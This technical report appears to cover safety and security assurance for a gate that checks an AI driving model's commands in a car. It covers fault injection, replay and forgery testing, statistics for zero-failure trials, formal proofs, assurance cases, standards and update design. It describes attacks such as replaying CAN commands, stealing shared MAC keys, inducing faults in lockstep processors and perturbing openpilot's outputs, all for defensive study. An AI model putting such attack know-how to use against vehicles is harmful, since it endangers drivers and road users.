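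| Power loss and reboot | Cut the power to each computer separately, at varied moments | Old commands accepted; time until good ones work again | No old command accepted; good commands work again within 0.1 s, or the fallback steers within 0.3 s |
| Overload | Fill the bus and the gate's processor with traffic | The longest delay of any good command; time to fallback | No controller acts on a command older than 10 ms; the fallback steers within 0.3 s |
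| Closed-loop driving | Connect the real gate to a simulator, then use a test track | Position, speed and gaps to other vehicles at the end | The car stays in its lane, hits nothing and stops where planned |

The 0.3 s consists of 0.1 s of rejected commands and 0.2 s for the fallback to take over. On the bend that needs 2.5 m/s², a gap that long makes the car drift 0.68 m in total, and the car has 0.85 m to spare. The maker should fix such criteria before testing starts, or people will be tempted to adjust them to fit the results.

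### Testing rules and injecting faults

A unit test gives one rule an input and compares the decision with the right answer. Testers should work out that answer from the requirement instead of copying it from the code. If the limit on lateral acceleration is 3 m/s², a turn at 30 m/s should pass with a radius of 301 m and fail with a radius of 299 m. The test has to run at several speeds, because a gate programmed with a fixed minimum radius of 300 m would pass every test at 30 m/s but permit 5.3 m/s² at 40 m/s.

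Planting mistakes in the rules shows whether the tests can catch them. Krishnamoorthy and Nandha made 15 deliberately faulty versions of their replay protection, and each failed at least one test. *opendbc* describes planting mistakes this way only for the coding-standard checks, not for the safety limits.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes each injected fault by its type, trigger condition, duration, severity and expected hazard. A test of the example car might freeze the camera image for 2 s as the car enters a bend, with lane departure as the expected hazard. The gate should start rejecting commands once the image is 100 ms old, and the fallback should be steering within another 0.3 s. The trigger matters because the same freeze on a straight road may do no harm.

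*FaultGene* (2026) describes a bench that injects faults into real computing hardware. It delays the timestamps on sensor data, shifts the sensors' assumed positions and angles, and flips bits in CPU and GPU registers. The errors spread through the driving software as they would in a car.

If a system withstands a million random bit flips on a test bench, that is little evidence that it can withstand an attacker who chooses when to cause a fault. Many safety processors run the same program on two cores in lockstep and raise an alarm if the results differ. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) reports that deliberately induced faults have worked even on lockstep processors with the highest automotive safety rating. One such fault is enough if it hits a decision that other protections depend on, such as the signature check in secure boot.

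### Replay, power loss and overload

Testers should run replay and forgery trials on equipment they own or have permission to attack, isolated from any car on the road. They should replay old commands from the same drive, from before a restart and from another car. To test forgery in simulation, Krishnamoorthy and Nandha changed each protected bit of 64 frames, one at a time, and their design rejected all 42,496 altered frames. On a bench, testers should also measure the torque at the steering motor, because a rejection in the log doesn't prove that the motor stayed still.

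Rejecting a message still uses resources. In two of Krishnamoorthy and Nandha's bench runs, a replayed frame arrived just before a genuine one and the receive buffer overflowed, which a tester who counted only accepted replays would have missed. They enlarged the buffer from 32 to 128 words.

A power cut is most likely to expose a fault while the computer is saving its counter. Krishnamoorthy and Nandha simulated 26 series of 3,000 cuts during flash writes and erases, and the design never reused a counter value. They also damaged 16,000 stored records in the way an interrupted write does, and the check code detected all of them. A simpler checksum missed 136 of 4,000. On the real board, they reset both ends 289 times in an hour, but the flash memory kept its power throughout, and they switched the whole board off only once. A carmaker would need to test many real power cuts, with the gate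 and the steering controller losing power separately.

Under overload, the average delay can hide late commands. If 99% of commands arrive in 2 ms and 1% take 200 ms, the average is about 4 ms, well inside a 10 ms limit, but at 100 commands per second, one command every second arrives too late to use. Testers should report the longest delay and the longest run of missing commands. If urgent frames fill the bus completely, no setting in the gate will get its commands through, and the test is then whether the independent channel takes over in time.

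### Driving with the gate in place

Playing a recorded drive through the gate is an easy way to count the good commands it blocks. But the recording continues as if the car had carried out every command, so it cannot show where the car would go after a rejection. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, open-loop tests like this one score a model in situations the human driver got into, whereas a closed-loop test uses situations that result from the model's own driving. In a closed-loop test, each movement of the car changes the model's next camera image.

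comma.ai's *Safety* page says that the company runs three kinds of test before each release: with software alone, with the real hardware connected to a simulation, and in a vehicle. Published experiments often stop at software. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, connected openpilot to the MetaDrive simulator, where the panda's checks were not available. They wrote their own version of its range check instead, while Zhou and colleagues had only kept their altered commands within the panda's limits. A rewritten rule can show whether the rule is a good one, but not how the real board behaves when it restarts, runs late or contains a programming error.

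Chen and colleagues altered the measured distance to the car ahead, the model's steering curvature, or both, by amounts that misleading images had caused in earlier research. Without any safety mechanism, every run ended in an accident. A simulated driver with a 2.5 s reaction time prevented some of them, and the researchers also tried adding the range check:

| What they altered | Accidents prevented by the driver alone | By the driver and the range check |
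|---|---|---|
| Distance | 48 of 120 | 54 of 120 |
| Curvature | 58 of 120 | 55 of 120 |
| Both | 83 of 120 | 46 of 120 |

The range check made little difference for distance or curvature alone. The curvature error, for example, was only 3%, and a limit on command size will usually let through a change that small. A gate tested only with out-of-range commands can therefore pass every test and still miss this kind of error. For the example car, the tests should include the slow 1 m drift out of its lane and a gentle acceleration towards a slower vehicle.

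The last row of the table is harder to explain. Chen and colleagues found that the driver did worse with all the safety mechanisms on than alone, and they mainly blame automatic emergency braking, which overrode the driver. But emergency braking was off in the runs with 46 prevented accidents. The range check, or the way the simulation combined it with the driver's actions, may have interfered. A maker who got this result would have to find the cause, because the gate might be blocking the driver's corrections.

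openpilot also crashed in 12 of 120 runs that nobody had disturbed, 10 of them when the car ahead braked suddenly to a stop. Testers need these undisturbed runs, or they will count the model's ordinary failures as effects of the fault.

Another common error is to score a monitor only on whether it detected the danger. *AutoAgent0* (2026) shows a simulated encounter with animals crossing the road. One monitor requested braking, but the software that chose between plans preferred the original plan because it had a higher score. The car braked later and still hit the animals, yet the monitor would have passed a test of detection alone. The paper uses this example to promote its own system, which stopped the car, so it is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs. It does show why closed-loop driving tests should be judged by the state of the vehicle at the end.

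### What zero failures can show

If testers replay 3,000 old commands and the steering controller accepts none, the 95% upper bound on the probability p that a replay gets through is about 0.1%. This assumes that p is the same for every replay and that the replays are independent, so the chance of no acceptances is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on medical trials, gives the general formula as 1 − α^(1/n), where n is the number of attempts and α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. At that confidence level, the bound is close to 3/n when n is large.

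The 95% means that a run without failures would have at most a 5% chance of happening if the true rate were above the bound, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound. Calculating that chance would also require an assumption about which rates were plausible before the test, and with no failures in the data, the result depends heavily on that assumption.

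The formula gives very different bounds for the results that Krishnamoorthy and Nandha report:

| Result | Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Replays rejected on the physical bus | 10 | 26% |
| Replays rejected after simulated reboots | 1,695 | 0.18% |
| Genuine commands accepted in the replay test | 32,978 | 1 in 11,000 |
| Genuine commands accepted in an hour of resets | 7,129,630 | 1 in 2.4 million |

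On their own, the ten replays on real wires don't rule out a receiver that accepts one replay in four. The mathematics of the counter and tag gives a better reason to trust the design, while the trials check for mistakes in its implementation.

Even the 0.1% bound from 3,000 trials gives little assurance against an attacker. At a success rate of 0.1%, an attacker sending 100 replays a second would get one through every ten seconds on average. To show by testing alone that false commands succeed no more often than random guesses at a 24-bit tag, testers would need about 50 million trials without a failure, which would take almost six days at 100 a second.

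The bound also applies only to trials like those the testers ran. Suppose a programming error makes the controller accept an old command when a 16-bit counter is at one particular value out of 65,536. If the 3,000 trials use random counter values, there is only a 4.5% chance that any of them will hit it. An attacker who knows about the error can wait for that value and succeed every time. Testers should deliberately try special cases, such as the last value before a counter wraps, and report them separately from the random trials.

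Developers can also make the statistics unreliable without meaning to, by adjusting a system to pass the test. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers such systems. If a replay attack gets through, and the team fixes the error and repeats the same 3,000 trials, passing all of them shows mainly that the fix worked on those trials. Someone outside the team should choose new trials.

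### False rejections and bursts

At 100 commands a second, a gate that wrongly rejects one good command in a million does so about once every 2.8 hours. In a fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive for an hour a day, that is 36,000 false rejections a day. Showing that the rate is no higher than one in a million takes about 3 million good commands without a rejection, or 8.3 hours of driving.

One false rejection does no harm, but ten in a row start the fallback. If false rejections were independent, the chance of ten given commands all being falsely rejected would be (10⁻⁶)¹⁰, or 10⁻⁶⁰, and cars would practically never start the fallback by mistake.

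Real rejections tend to come in bursts, because a lost counter, a loose connector or an overloaded processor affects many commands together. Salako and Zhao (2022) model this in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* by giving a failure that follows another failure its own probability. Suppose the overall rate is still one in a million, but after one false rejection the next command has a 90% chance of failing too. Bursts then last ten commands on average and start about every 28 hours. The chance that a burst reaches ten commands is 0.9⁹, or 39%, so the car starts its fallback by mistake about once every 72 hours of driving. Across the fleet, that is about 1,400 unnecessary fallbacks a day, some of them on motorways. Testers should therefore report how long bursts last as well as how often commands fail.

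Dependence also weakens the evidence from replay trials. If the 3,000 replays came from 30 sessions of 100, and all replays in a session shared the same start-up and counter state, they could provide as little evidence as 30 independent trials. The upper bound would then be 9.5% instead of 0.1%.

Failures in testing often share causes too. Bu, Dai and colleagues (USENIX, *VehicleSec '25 Technical Sessions*, 2025) used a simulator to find situations in which Autoware's automated parking went wrong. The 74 they found came from only five underlying problems. Fixing one problem could remove a dozen failures, so the number of failed tests is a poor measure of how much work remains.

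### What a proof adds

Formal verification uses mathematics to check every case in a model of a gate, whereas tests check only a sample of the gate's behavior. The model in *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) has more than 2 million states and 2 billion transitions between them. A program proved that the whole model has the required safety properties. Checking every case with road tests or simulation would be impractical.

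Such a proof holds only under its assumptions. To keep the calculation manageable, *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) considered only combinations of failures within the scope of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, and limited how far the program searched. An attacker may cause a combination of failures that would almost never occur by chance.

Krishnamoorthy and Nandha proved that their receiver accepts a counter only if it is 1 to 65,536 above the last accepted one. The proof excludes values near the top of the 48-bit range, where the arithmetic overflows and an old message could pass again. At 100 messages a second the counter would take about 89,000 years to reach those values, so the exclusion is reasonable, but the prototype doesn't check for them.

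Other assumptions fail more easily. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves that a set of rules for keeping a safe distance prevents collisions, but notes that the car must still detect while driving whether the proof's assumptions hold. For example, the assumed limit on how hard the car ahead can brake no longer holds if that car crashes.

#### Networks that an attacker partly controls

*Process-Mining of Hypertraces* (Figge, Knuplesch and colleagues, 2026) uses formal verification to find which parts of a car's network an attacker must control to break a given protection. Three of the four researchers work for a Mercedes-Benz software company. Their model follows battery data from a controller inside the car, through a gateway and a telematics unit, to a service in the manufacturer's cloud.

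The model has four computers and three network segments. For each of these seven parts, the attacker may have read access, write access, both or neither, which gives 4⁷, or 16,384, combinations. Read access to a computer also reveals its keys, and write access lets the attacker send messages in its name. For each combination, the researchers asked whether the data stays secret and whether data that reaches the cloud service came from the battery controller. These two questions make 32,768 cases in total.

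The Tamarin Prover, a program for analysing security protocols, looks for a sequence of messages that breaks a property. Checking every combination of attacker access would take over nine hours, even at one second per case. The researchers shortened this by starting with an attacker who has no access and adding access step by step. An attack that works with some access also works with more, so the program can skip every larger combination that includes the same access.

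To break secrecy, the attacker needed only to read the telematics unit, the cloud service or the network segment that contained either of them. To forge battery data, the attacker had to read the signing key from the battery controller and write to the gateway, the telematics unit or one of the two segments inside the car. The team then combined the attacks that Tamarin found into a single diagram of the steps they share, which helps engineers decide where to block them.

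The same method could show what an attacker must control to forge a steering command in the example car. The answer would differ only in that an attacker could read the MAC key from either the gate or the steering controller, which share it, whereas only the battery controller has its private key.

These findings describe a fictional protocol that the researchers made insecure on purpose, so they are not evidence about any production car. The model also leaves out attackers who suppress or modify messages, so it could not reveal an attack that stops braking commands from arriving if it were applied unchanged to the example car. The authenticity property requires only that the battery controller sent the data at some earlier time, so a replay would not count as a failure. For steering commands, engineers would have to add requirements that the service accept each command only once and reject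 commands that are too old.

Tamarin treats cryptography as unbreakable, so it would not reveal that a tag is short enough to guess. It also analyses the protocol's design, not the code in the car, so engineers still need to test the findings on real hardware, as the CAN XL researchers did.

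## Building one argument for safety and security, and keeping it valid

An assurance case is a structured argument with a top claim about the vehicle, smaller claims that together imply it, and evidence for each of the smallest claims. The evidence might include a bench test showing that the steering controller rejects a replayed command, or a calculation showing that the fallback has time to act. Neither result alone shows that the car is safe, so the argument must connect them. Engineers usually draw it as a tree, so a reader can start from any test report and find the claim it supports.

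Test reports alone don't make a safety and security argument, which must also explain how the evidence supports the conclusion. Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward a Harmonized Approach* that carmakers' public safety reports often only imply this reasoning.

### A worked case for the example car

The top claim for the example car could read: within the stated faults and attacker abilities, no automated command takes the car outside its safe envelope, and neither does the loss of one. The maker then has to state the limits of that claim:

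- Faults: any single hardware fault, a power cut to any one computer, and any output at all from the driving model.
- Attackers: anyone who controls the AI computer, the infotainment computer or the telematics unit, and who can read, send or block messages on the shared wires.
- Outside the claim: the driver's own pedals and steering wheel, anyone who opens up the gate's chip, and anyone who has the maker's signing key.

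The maker should also say whether the claim covers a fault and an attack that happen at the same time. An attacker who already has access to the car's systems can wait months for a fault, so the maker cannot safely assume that the two never coincide.

Five smaller claims support the top one:

| Claim | What it states | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Path | The actuator controllers accept automated commands only from the gate or from the independent fallback channel, which has its own limits | The inventory of paths; bench tests with forged commands |
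| Rules | Every command the gate passes leaves the car in a state from which the fallback can bring it to safety | Calculations of stopping distance and drift; closed-loop driving tests |
| Message | The commands and measurements that the gate and the controllers act on are genuine and recent | Tests of replay, forgery and delay; a proof of the protocol |
| Integrity | The gate's code, limits and keys are the ones the maker approved | Tests of secure boot; attestation records; an audit of key handling |
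| Fallback | When a command is blocked or missing, something else controls the car in time | The measured switching time; driving tests on the sharpest permitted bend |

If a harmful command reaches the steering without passing the gate or the fallback's limits, the path claim is false. If the command went through the gate, either the gate wasn't running the approved checks (the integrity claim is false), the checks were wrong (the rules claim is false), or they relied on a false or outdated message (the message claim is false). If the gate blocked a command and the car then left its lane, the fallback claim is false.

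In *Using Assurance Cases to Prevent Malicious Behaviour from Targeting Safety Vulnerabilities* (2023), Bandur, Lawford and colleagues write into each step of their arguments the question of how the claim could be false even if everything below it is true. For the example car, the claim could fail if the steering motor breaks or if the road is more slippery than the rules allow for. The maker can rely on the supplier's safety case for the motor, but has to state the lowest acceptable grip as an assumption.

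The path claim depends on an inventory that may be incomplete. For claims of this kind, Bandur and colleagues add a second claim about how completeness was checked, for example that an independent team looked for missing items and found none.

Writing the argument out can expose a gap between two parts that each passed their tests. The gate's lane rule triggers when the car is 0.4 m off its path. The fallback test allows a drift of 0.68 m on a bend that needs 2.5 m/s² of lateral acceleration, and a car in mid-lane has 0.85 m to spare. But if the car is already 0.4 m towards the outside of the bend when its steering commands stop, it drifts to 1.08 m off its path and crosses the line. Restricting the car to bends that need at most 2 m/s² cuts the drift to 0.27 m and the total to 0.67 m. This calculation still assumes the car isn't already moving outwards when the commands stop, so the fallback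 claim needs evidence about the car's sideways speed as well as its position.

### Removing one protection at a time

Taking a protection out of the finished case shows which claims depend on it:

| Removed | Path | Rules | Message | Integrity | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay protection | Falls | True when the gate checked the command, but not later | Falls | Stands | Falls |
| Tamper detection | Stands | Loses its support | Loses its support | Loses its support | Loses its support if the gate starts the fallback |
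| Fail-closed design | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls | True but empty |
| The fallback itself | Stands | Falls | Stands | Stands | Falls |

If the controllers check tags but not freshness values, a device on the bus can resend any command the gate once approved, and both the message claim and the path claim fail. The gate's approval was correct only for the car's speed at the time. A turn with a radius of 75 m requires a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s² at 15 m/s, which is within the limit, but 12 m/s² at 30 m/s, which is not. The device can also resend old commands while the fallback is steering.

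Removing tamper detection may not change how the car drives. The gate may still run exactly the code that the testers examined, but the maker can no longer show this, and an assessor should give an unsupported claim no more credit than a false one.

If the gate passes commands whenever a check fails or can't finish, an attacker can get commands through just by making the checks fail. The actuator controllers would accept commands without valid tags, and an altered gate would start up despite failing secure boot. The fallback claim, that rejecting a command never leads to a bad outcome, would still be technically true, but only because no command is ever rejected. A reviewer who only counts how many claims have evidence could miss this.

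A security argument can be complete even when the car is unsafe to drive. Without a fallback, all the evidence for the message and integrity claims still holds, but the car crosses the lane line 0.92 s after losing its steering on a bend that requires 2 m/s² of lateral acceleration. The rules claim also fails, because it defines a safe state by what the fallback can still do.

### Why the probabilities do not multiply

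Safety engineers are used to ending an argument with a number, and they may be tempted to do the same for attacks. For example, a maker might estimate that an intruder has a 1% chance of getting into the telematics unit, a 10% chance of then getting past the gateway, and a 1% chance of then defeating the gate. Multiplying these gives an overall chance of 1 in 100,000.

All three figures can change. A flawed library shared by the telematics unit and the gateway would raise the 10% figure to 100%, and a published method for defeating the gate would raise the last figure from 1% to 100%. Either would affect every car of that model at once.

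The result also doesn't show how the harm is spread. In a fleet of 100,000 cars, a fault that occurs independently in each car with a chance of 1 in 100,000 would affect one car on average. An attack on the whole fleet with the same chance of success has the same average, but it would affect either no cars or all of them. Emergency services could handle one affected car but not 100,000.

Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, conclude that the uncertainty in such estimates rules out a single meaningful measure of risk. They would still use likelihood to decide how much confidence a claim needs. An attack that needs only a phone app calls for stronger evidence than one that needs an hour under the bonnet.

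Some numbers belong in the security argument, provided their conditions are stated with them. For example, the argument can soundly state that someone without the key needs 47 hours on average to guess one 24-bit tag at 100 attempts a second. That figure doesn't measure how likely it is that someone has the key, which needs a different kind of evidence.

The overall risk is at most a sum:

P(unsafe command) ≤ P(hardware fault) + P(model's mistake) + P(attack)

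Using better hardware to reduce the first term from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ per hour barely changes the total if the other two terms are larger or unknown. A maker who reports only the first term as the failure probability omits the two terms that a gate is meant to control.

### Channels that share a key or an update server

The fallback channel in the example car is supposed to work when the gate doesn't. If each fails independently with a probability of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the calculated chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻¹⁰. But if both get their software from one update server, and once in ten years it delivers a release that disables them both, that alone gives a joint failure rate of about 10⁻⁵ per hour, since ten years is 87,600 hours. This is roughly 100,000 times the calculated figure and about the same as the failure rate of one channel, so the fallback adds almost no protection.

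Adding a second computer for safety can make a vehicle less secure if both computers hold the same key. If the gate and the fallback channel share a key for the steering controller, an intruder can steal it from whichever is easier to break into and then send commands as either of them.

*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), the report of the British and Japanese project TIGARS, advises makers not to assume that channels fail independently, and to estimate the correlation from experiments where possible. It suggests using different training data, development tools and suppliers for different channels, and separating the development team from the testers. It also warns that every added channel increases complexity and gives attackers more to attack.

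For the example car, this means a separate key for each channel, separate approval of each channel's updates, and a delay between the updates. If the car drives for a week with the updated gate before the fallback channel is updated, a fault in the gate's release is likely to appear while the fallback channel still works. If the channels have to share something, such as a power supply, the maker should treat it in the case as a single point of failure and give direct evidence for it.

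### One case or two

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud started the line of work known as security-informed safety from the view that a system has to be secure to be safe. Their paper *Security-Informed Safety* (2013) takes an existing safety case and examines what an attacker could do to each claim. They tried this on an outline case for a device such as a medical infusion pump. The claims about training and configuration kept their wording but needed more detail. They also added new claims, such as that the device does not help anyone attack it or other systems. The claim that the supplier delivers a device equivalent to the one the evaluators examined became especially important, since someone could tamper with the device during delivery.

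Bloomfield and colleagues found that a significant part of the safety case had to deal with security explicitly, and they expected it to be hard to show that security risks are as low as reasonably practicable. Theirs was an outline rather than a complete case for a product, but the British government has since accepted that a safety case needs to address security. *Security-informed safety*, guidance from the government's protective security authority, NPSA, calls a safety case without security "incomplete and unconvincing".

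*Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper about a Chinese word that covers both safety and security, interprets the slogan "if it's not secure, it's not safe" to mean that a security problem may defeat a safety argument without itself being a safety problem. This is more exact than treating safety and security as the same thing, as the slogan can suggest. Copying the owner's address from the telematics unit is a security failure that has no effect on the brakes. If someone copies the gate's key, the car may still drive normally for years, but the path claim has lost its basis.

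Johnson and Kelly would keep separate safety and security cases, written by different teams that exchange specific information at agreed points. Safety engineers value openness, but security engineers have reasons to keep details secret, because attackers can use a published safety argument to find where the system is weak. Security teams also tend to be smaller, so they can't attend every safety meeting.

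In the example car, the security team could promise that only the maker's signing service can produce a file that the gate will load. The safety team would rely on that promise in the integrity claim without knowing how the signing service works. If the security team found a flaw in the service, it would have to tell the safety team, which would reopen the claim.

The evidence for this arrangement is limited. In a later thesis, Johnson partially evaluates it through case studies and finds "some utility". The Safety Critical Systems Club's *Security Informed Safety* (2025) turns the framework into practical guidance, but the club's working group was still developing advice on evaluating risks where safety and security meet.

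The third option is a single merged case. Bandur and colleagues built one in 2018 for wireless software updates, treating safety and security as equals. It helped them find a vulnerability in an implementation of Uptane, an open framework for securing vehicle updates. They later came to doubt the equal treatment, and now recommend writing the safety case first and then reworking each part to account for malicious intent.

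They also warn against adding a security claim beside each safety claim, because this duplicates work and hides conflicts between the two. In their example, which is about paper coffee cups, the safety claim is that storage protects the cups from moisture and toxic substances. They rewrite this claim to cover restricted, monitored storage in which nothing can harm the cups by accident or on purpose, rather than adding a separate claim about intruders. They have not yet compared the method with a more traditional analysis, and they say it is not a full security analysis.

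A merged argument seems better for the gate because all five claims have to hold against both faults and attacks, and the same test often provides evidence for both. If separate teams had owned the lane rule and the fallback, they could easily have missed the gap between the two. The rest of the car's security, such as privacy and theft, can stay in a separate case. So can details that would help an attacker, provided the assessor can see them.

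Who keeps the evidence may matter more than how the maker structures the argument. *Security Assurance Cases for Road Vehicles* (Mohamad, Åström and colleagues, 2020) studied a carmaker and a truck maker in Sweden, with 28 participants in all. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (Mohamad, 2023), a doctoral thesis drawing on wider research, found that companies mostly handle security evidence team by team, with no framework for the whole organisation, and that the main problems are organisational, not technical. It also found that published methods for building security cases did not adequately meet industry's needs and lacked checks on the quality of the case.

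A supplier may test the steering controller's tags while another department changes the gateway, and nobody checks whether the old test still applies. Each item of evidence therefore needs a named owner, a software version and a link to the claim it supports.

### What the standards ask for

No single standard covers the whole boundary:

| Standard | Subject | What it means for the gate |
|---|---|---|
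| ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) | Hazards from faults in electronics and software | Rate each hazard; show that a fault in the AI computer can't disable the gate and that the fallback acts within the fault-tolerant time |
| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Cybersecurity from design to the end of support | Analyse threats to the gate and its keys; argue that the protection is sufficient; handle new vulnerabilities |
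| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards that occur with no fault, such as a camera system misreading a scene | Show that the rules catch or limit such errors, and that the gate's own needless interventions are acceptably safe |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety of AI in road vehicles | Specify what the model must do by itself and which of its errors the gate has to handle; justify the training and test data |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | Design and testing of automated driving systems | Fit the gate and fallback into a safety case for the whole vehicle |
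| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | Criteria for judging the safety case of an autonomous product | Give an assessor a complete argument, including its assumptions and how the maker will monitor the car in use |

Several of the standards call for an explicit argument. Mohamad and colleagues explain that ISO 26262 allows release for production only with "sufficient evidence for confidence in the achievement of functional safety", which the safety case can provide. They read ISO/SAE 21434, which was still a draft at the time, as requiring a cybersecurity case. UL 4600 sets out how to judge a safety case, but Loba and colleagues point out that it gives no process or requirements for building one.

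These standards leave engineering decisions to the maker, such as this car's 3 m/s² limit on sideways acceleration and its 24-bit tag. A certificate of conformity therefore shows that the maker followed a recognised process, but the assessor still has to judge whether the limits are right.

### What the regulations require

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but UN regulations bind vehicle makers in the countries that apply them. Under Regulation 155, a maker first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, which must cover development, production and the years after sale. Then, for each type of vehicle, it must assess the risks, add and test protections, and be able to detect and respond to attacks. The Official Journal of the European Union published the current text in January 2025 as *UN Regulation No. 155*.

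Regulation 156 does the same for software updates. The maker must protect updates against tampering, keep track of which software affects approved functions, and assess whether a change affects the approval. If an over-the-air update fails halfway, the car must return to the previous version or go into a safe state. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, says that Regulation 155 maps closely to ISO/SAE 21434 and that ISO 24089 is the closest standard to Regulation 156.

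In September 2026, a UN working group was considering separate approvals for components under Regulation 155, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. This could let a supplier get a gate approved once for several cars. The path and fallback claims would still need work on each car, because they depend on its wiring and steering.

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that they take effect in January 2027. One of the two texts, numbered 185 in the final amendments, is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle. The other is a global technical regulation that countries with different systems, such as the United States, can adopt.

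An assurance case is central to both. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the co-chair of the drafting group said that they rely more on the maker's safety management, safety case and on-road monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. UN News (2026) adds that makers need audited safety management throughout the system's life and must show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible.

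The new rules apply to systems that perform the entire driving task. If the example car's driver has to supervise, the car instead falls under regulation number 171, on driver assistance. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China's mandatory national standards will go further than the common text, adding more detailed technical requirements for level 3 and level 4 systems, which can drive without constant supervision.

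A safety case suits this technology because two makers may build very different gates. But it puts a heavy burden on the approval authority, whose staff must find the flaws in an argument that the maker has a strong incentive to make convincing. With a fixed test, such as stopping from 30 m/s for a stationary lorry, it is easier for a maker to design the car specifically to pass, but harder to explain away a failure. The maker of the example car should want to be assessed by both a safety case and fixed tests.

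### Which changes reopen the case

An assurance case describes one version of a car at one time. Johnson and Kelly note that security patches can arrive faster than engineers can repeat their analyses, so redoing the whole case after each change isn't practical. If each piece of evidence has a link to its claim, the maker can reopen only the affected parts:

| Change | Claims to reopen | What to redo |
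|---|---|---|
| New driving model | Rules; fallback if the model drives closer to the limits | Closed-loop tests with the gate in place |
| Higher steering limit | Rules, integrity, fallback | Drift calculations; a new signed settings file; tests on the sharpest bend |
| Replacement steering unit | Path, message, fallback | Confirm that it rejects commands without valid tags; install new keys; measure its response time |
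| New computer or gateway rule | Path | The search for routes around the gate |
| Permission to drive on snow | Rules, fallback | Every calculation that assumes a level of grip |
| Flaw in the telematics unit | None, if the case already assumes that an intruder controls it | Check that the flaw gives no ability beyond those in the top claim |
| Flaw in the gate or its HSM | Integrity first, then all the others | Repair the flaw, replace any exposed keys and repeat the affected tests |

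The telematics row shows the benefit of assuming a capable attacker from the start. A maker whose argument relies on a secure telematics unit has to reopen the argument for every new flaw in the unit. The maker of the example car still has to fix the flaw, but the argument for the brakes holds in the meantime.

A small change to a limit can have a large effect. If the maker allows bends that need 2.8 m/s² instead of 2.5 m/s² but leaves the fallback's limit at 3 m/s², the fallback has only 0.2 m/s² left to correct drift. The drift after a 0.3 s gap in steering is then 1.9 m instead of 0.68 m.

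The argument needs rechecking when the driving model changes, even though the top claim allows for any output. The closed-loop tests behind the rules claim used the old model, and a new one may make different mistakes. If it triggers the fallback ten times as often, any remaining weakness in the fallback adds ten times as much risk.

The new model may be better on average and still fail where the old one succeeded. The TIGARS researchers trained a neural network to recognise attacks in network traffic, then retrained it on twice as much data. Its accuracy on 170,603 test cases rose from 97.7% to 99%. But the retrained network got 784 cases wrong that the original had got right, nearly half of its errors. The share may be quite different for a driving model.

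In a car, the old model may have recognised a type of obstacle that the gate's LiDAR tends to miss. If the new model misses it too, the new model and the gate will fail together, and the average score won't show this. A maker should therefore compare the old and new models case by case, starting with the cases in which the gate's sensors perform badly.

Time alone can also weaken the argument. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that protections get weaker as attackers gain skill and better tools, which may shorten the useful life of equipment. TIGARS recommends reviewing the hazard analysis periodically, after changes to safety-related parts, and when new information about threats appears.

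### Updating the gate safely

Most repairs to the case reach the car as software updates, so the update system can restore any of the five claims or destroy them all. For the gate, an update could work like this:

1. The maker signs the new code and limits together, with a version number and the identity of the vehicle.
2. The gate receives them while the old version keeps running, and stores them in a separate part of its memory.
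3. Once the car has parked, the gate checks the signature, the version number and the vehicle's identity.
4. The gate restarts with the new version and tests itself, including the link to the fallback.
5. If the test fails, the gate goes back to the old version. If it succeeds, the gate raises the lowest version number it will accept.

Step 5 settles a conflict between safety and security. A safety engineer wants the gate to be able to return to the last version that worked, while a security engineer wants it to refuse old versions, which may have known flaws. Step 5 keeps the old version available only until the new one has passed its test.

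Signing the code and the limits file together matters because a mismatched pair could be dangerous even if both files are genuine. For example, if new code expects speed in metres per second and the old limits file uses kilometres per hour, the car has the wrong limits.

Researchers can check such a procedure mathematically. Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates*, modelled an update framework called UniSUF and used ProVerif, a program for analysing protocols, to verify that it keeps updates secret, genuine, unaltered, recent and in the right order. They also verified liveness, meaning that the update process eventually finishes. This matters because an attacker who can stop a car from ever finishing an update can prevent its flaws from being fixed. Like other protocol proofs, this one covers the design and assumes the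 underlying cryptography is sound.

Even a perfectly secure update system will deliver a maker's mistake to every car. In a fleet of 100,000, releasing an update to 1,000 cars a week before the rest limits the damage. If each of those cars drives for an hour a day, together they drive 7,000 hours that week, and a fault that occurs once in 1,000 hours would appear about seven times before the other cars received the update. An urgent security fix can't always wait a week, so the maker should decide in advance who may shorten the delay and what evidence they need.

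### Replacing a signature algorithm

A car that leaves the factory in 2027 may still be on the road in 2042. Its secure boot and updates both depend on digital signatures, which are safe only as long as nobody can work out the private key or forge a signature without it. Anyone who could do either, and could deliver a file to the gate, could install new code on it. The integrity claim would fail first, because the altered gate would be producing the MACs on the steering commands, however strong those MACs were.

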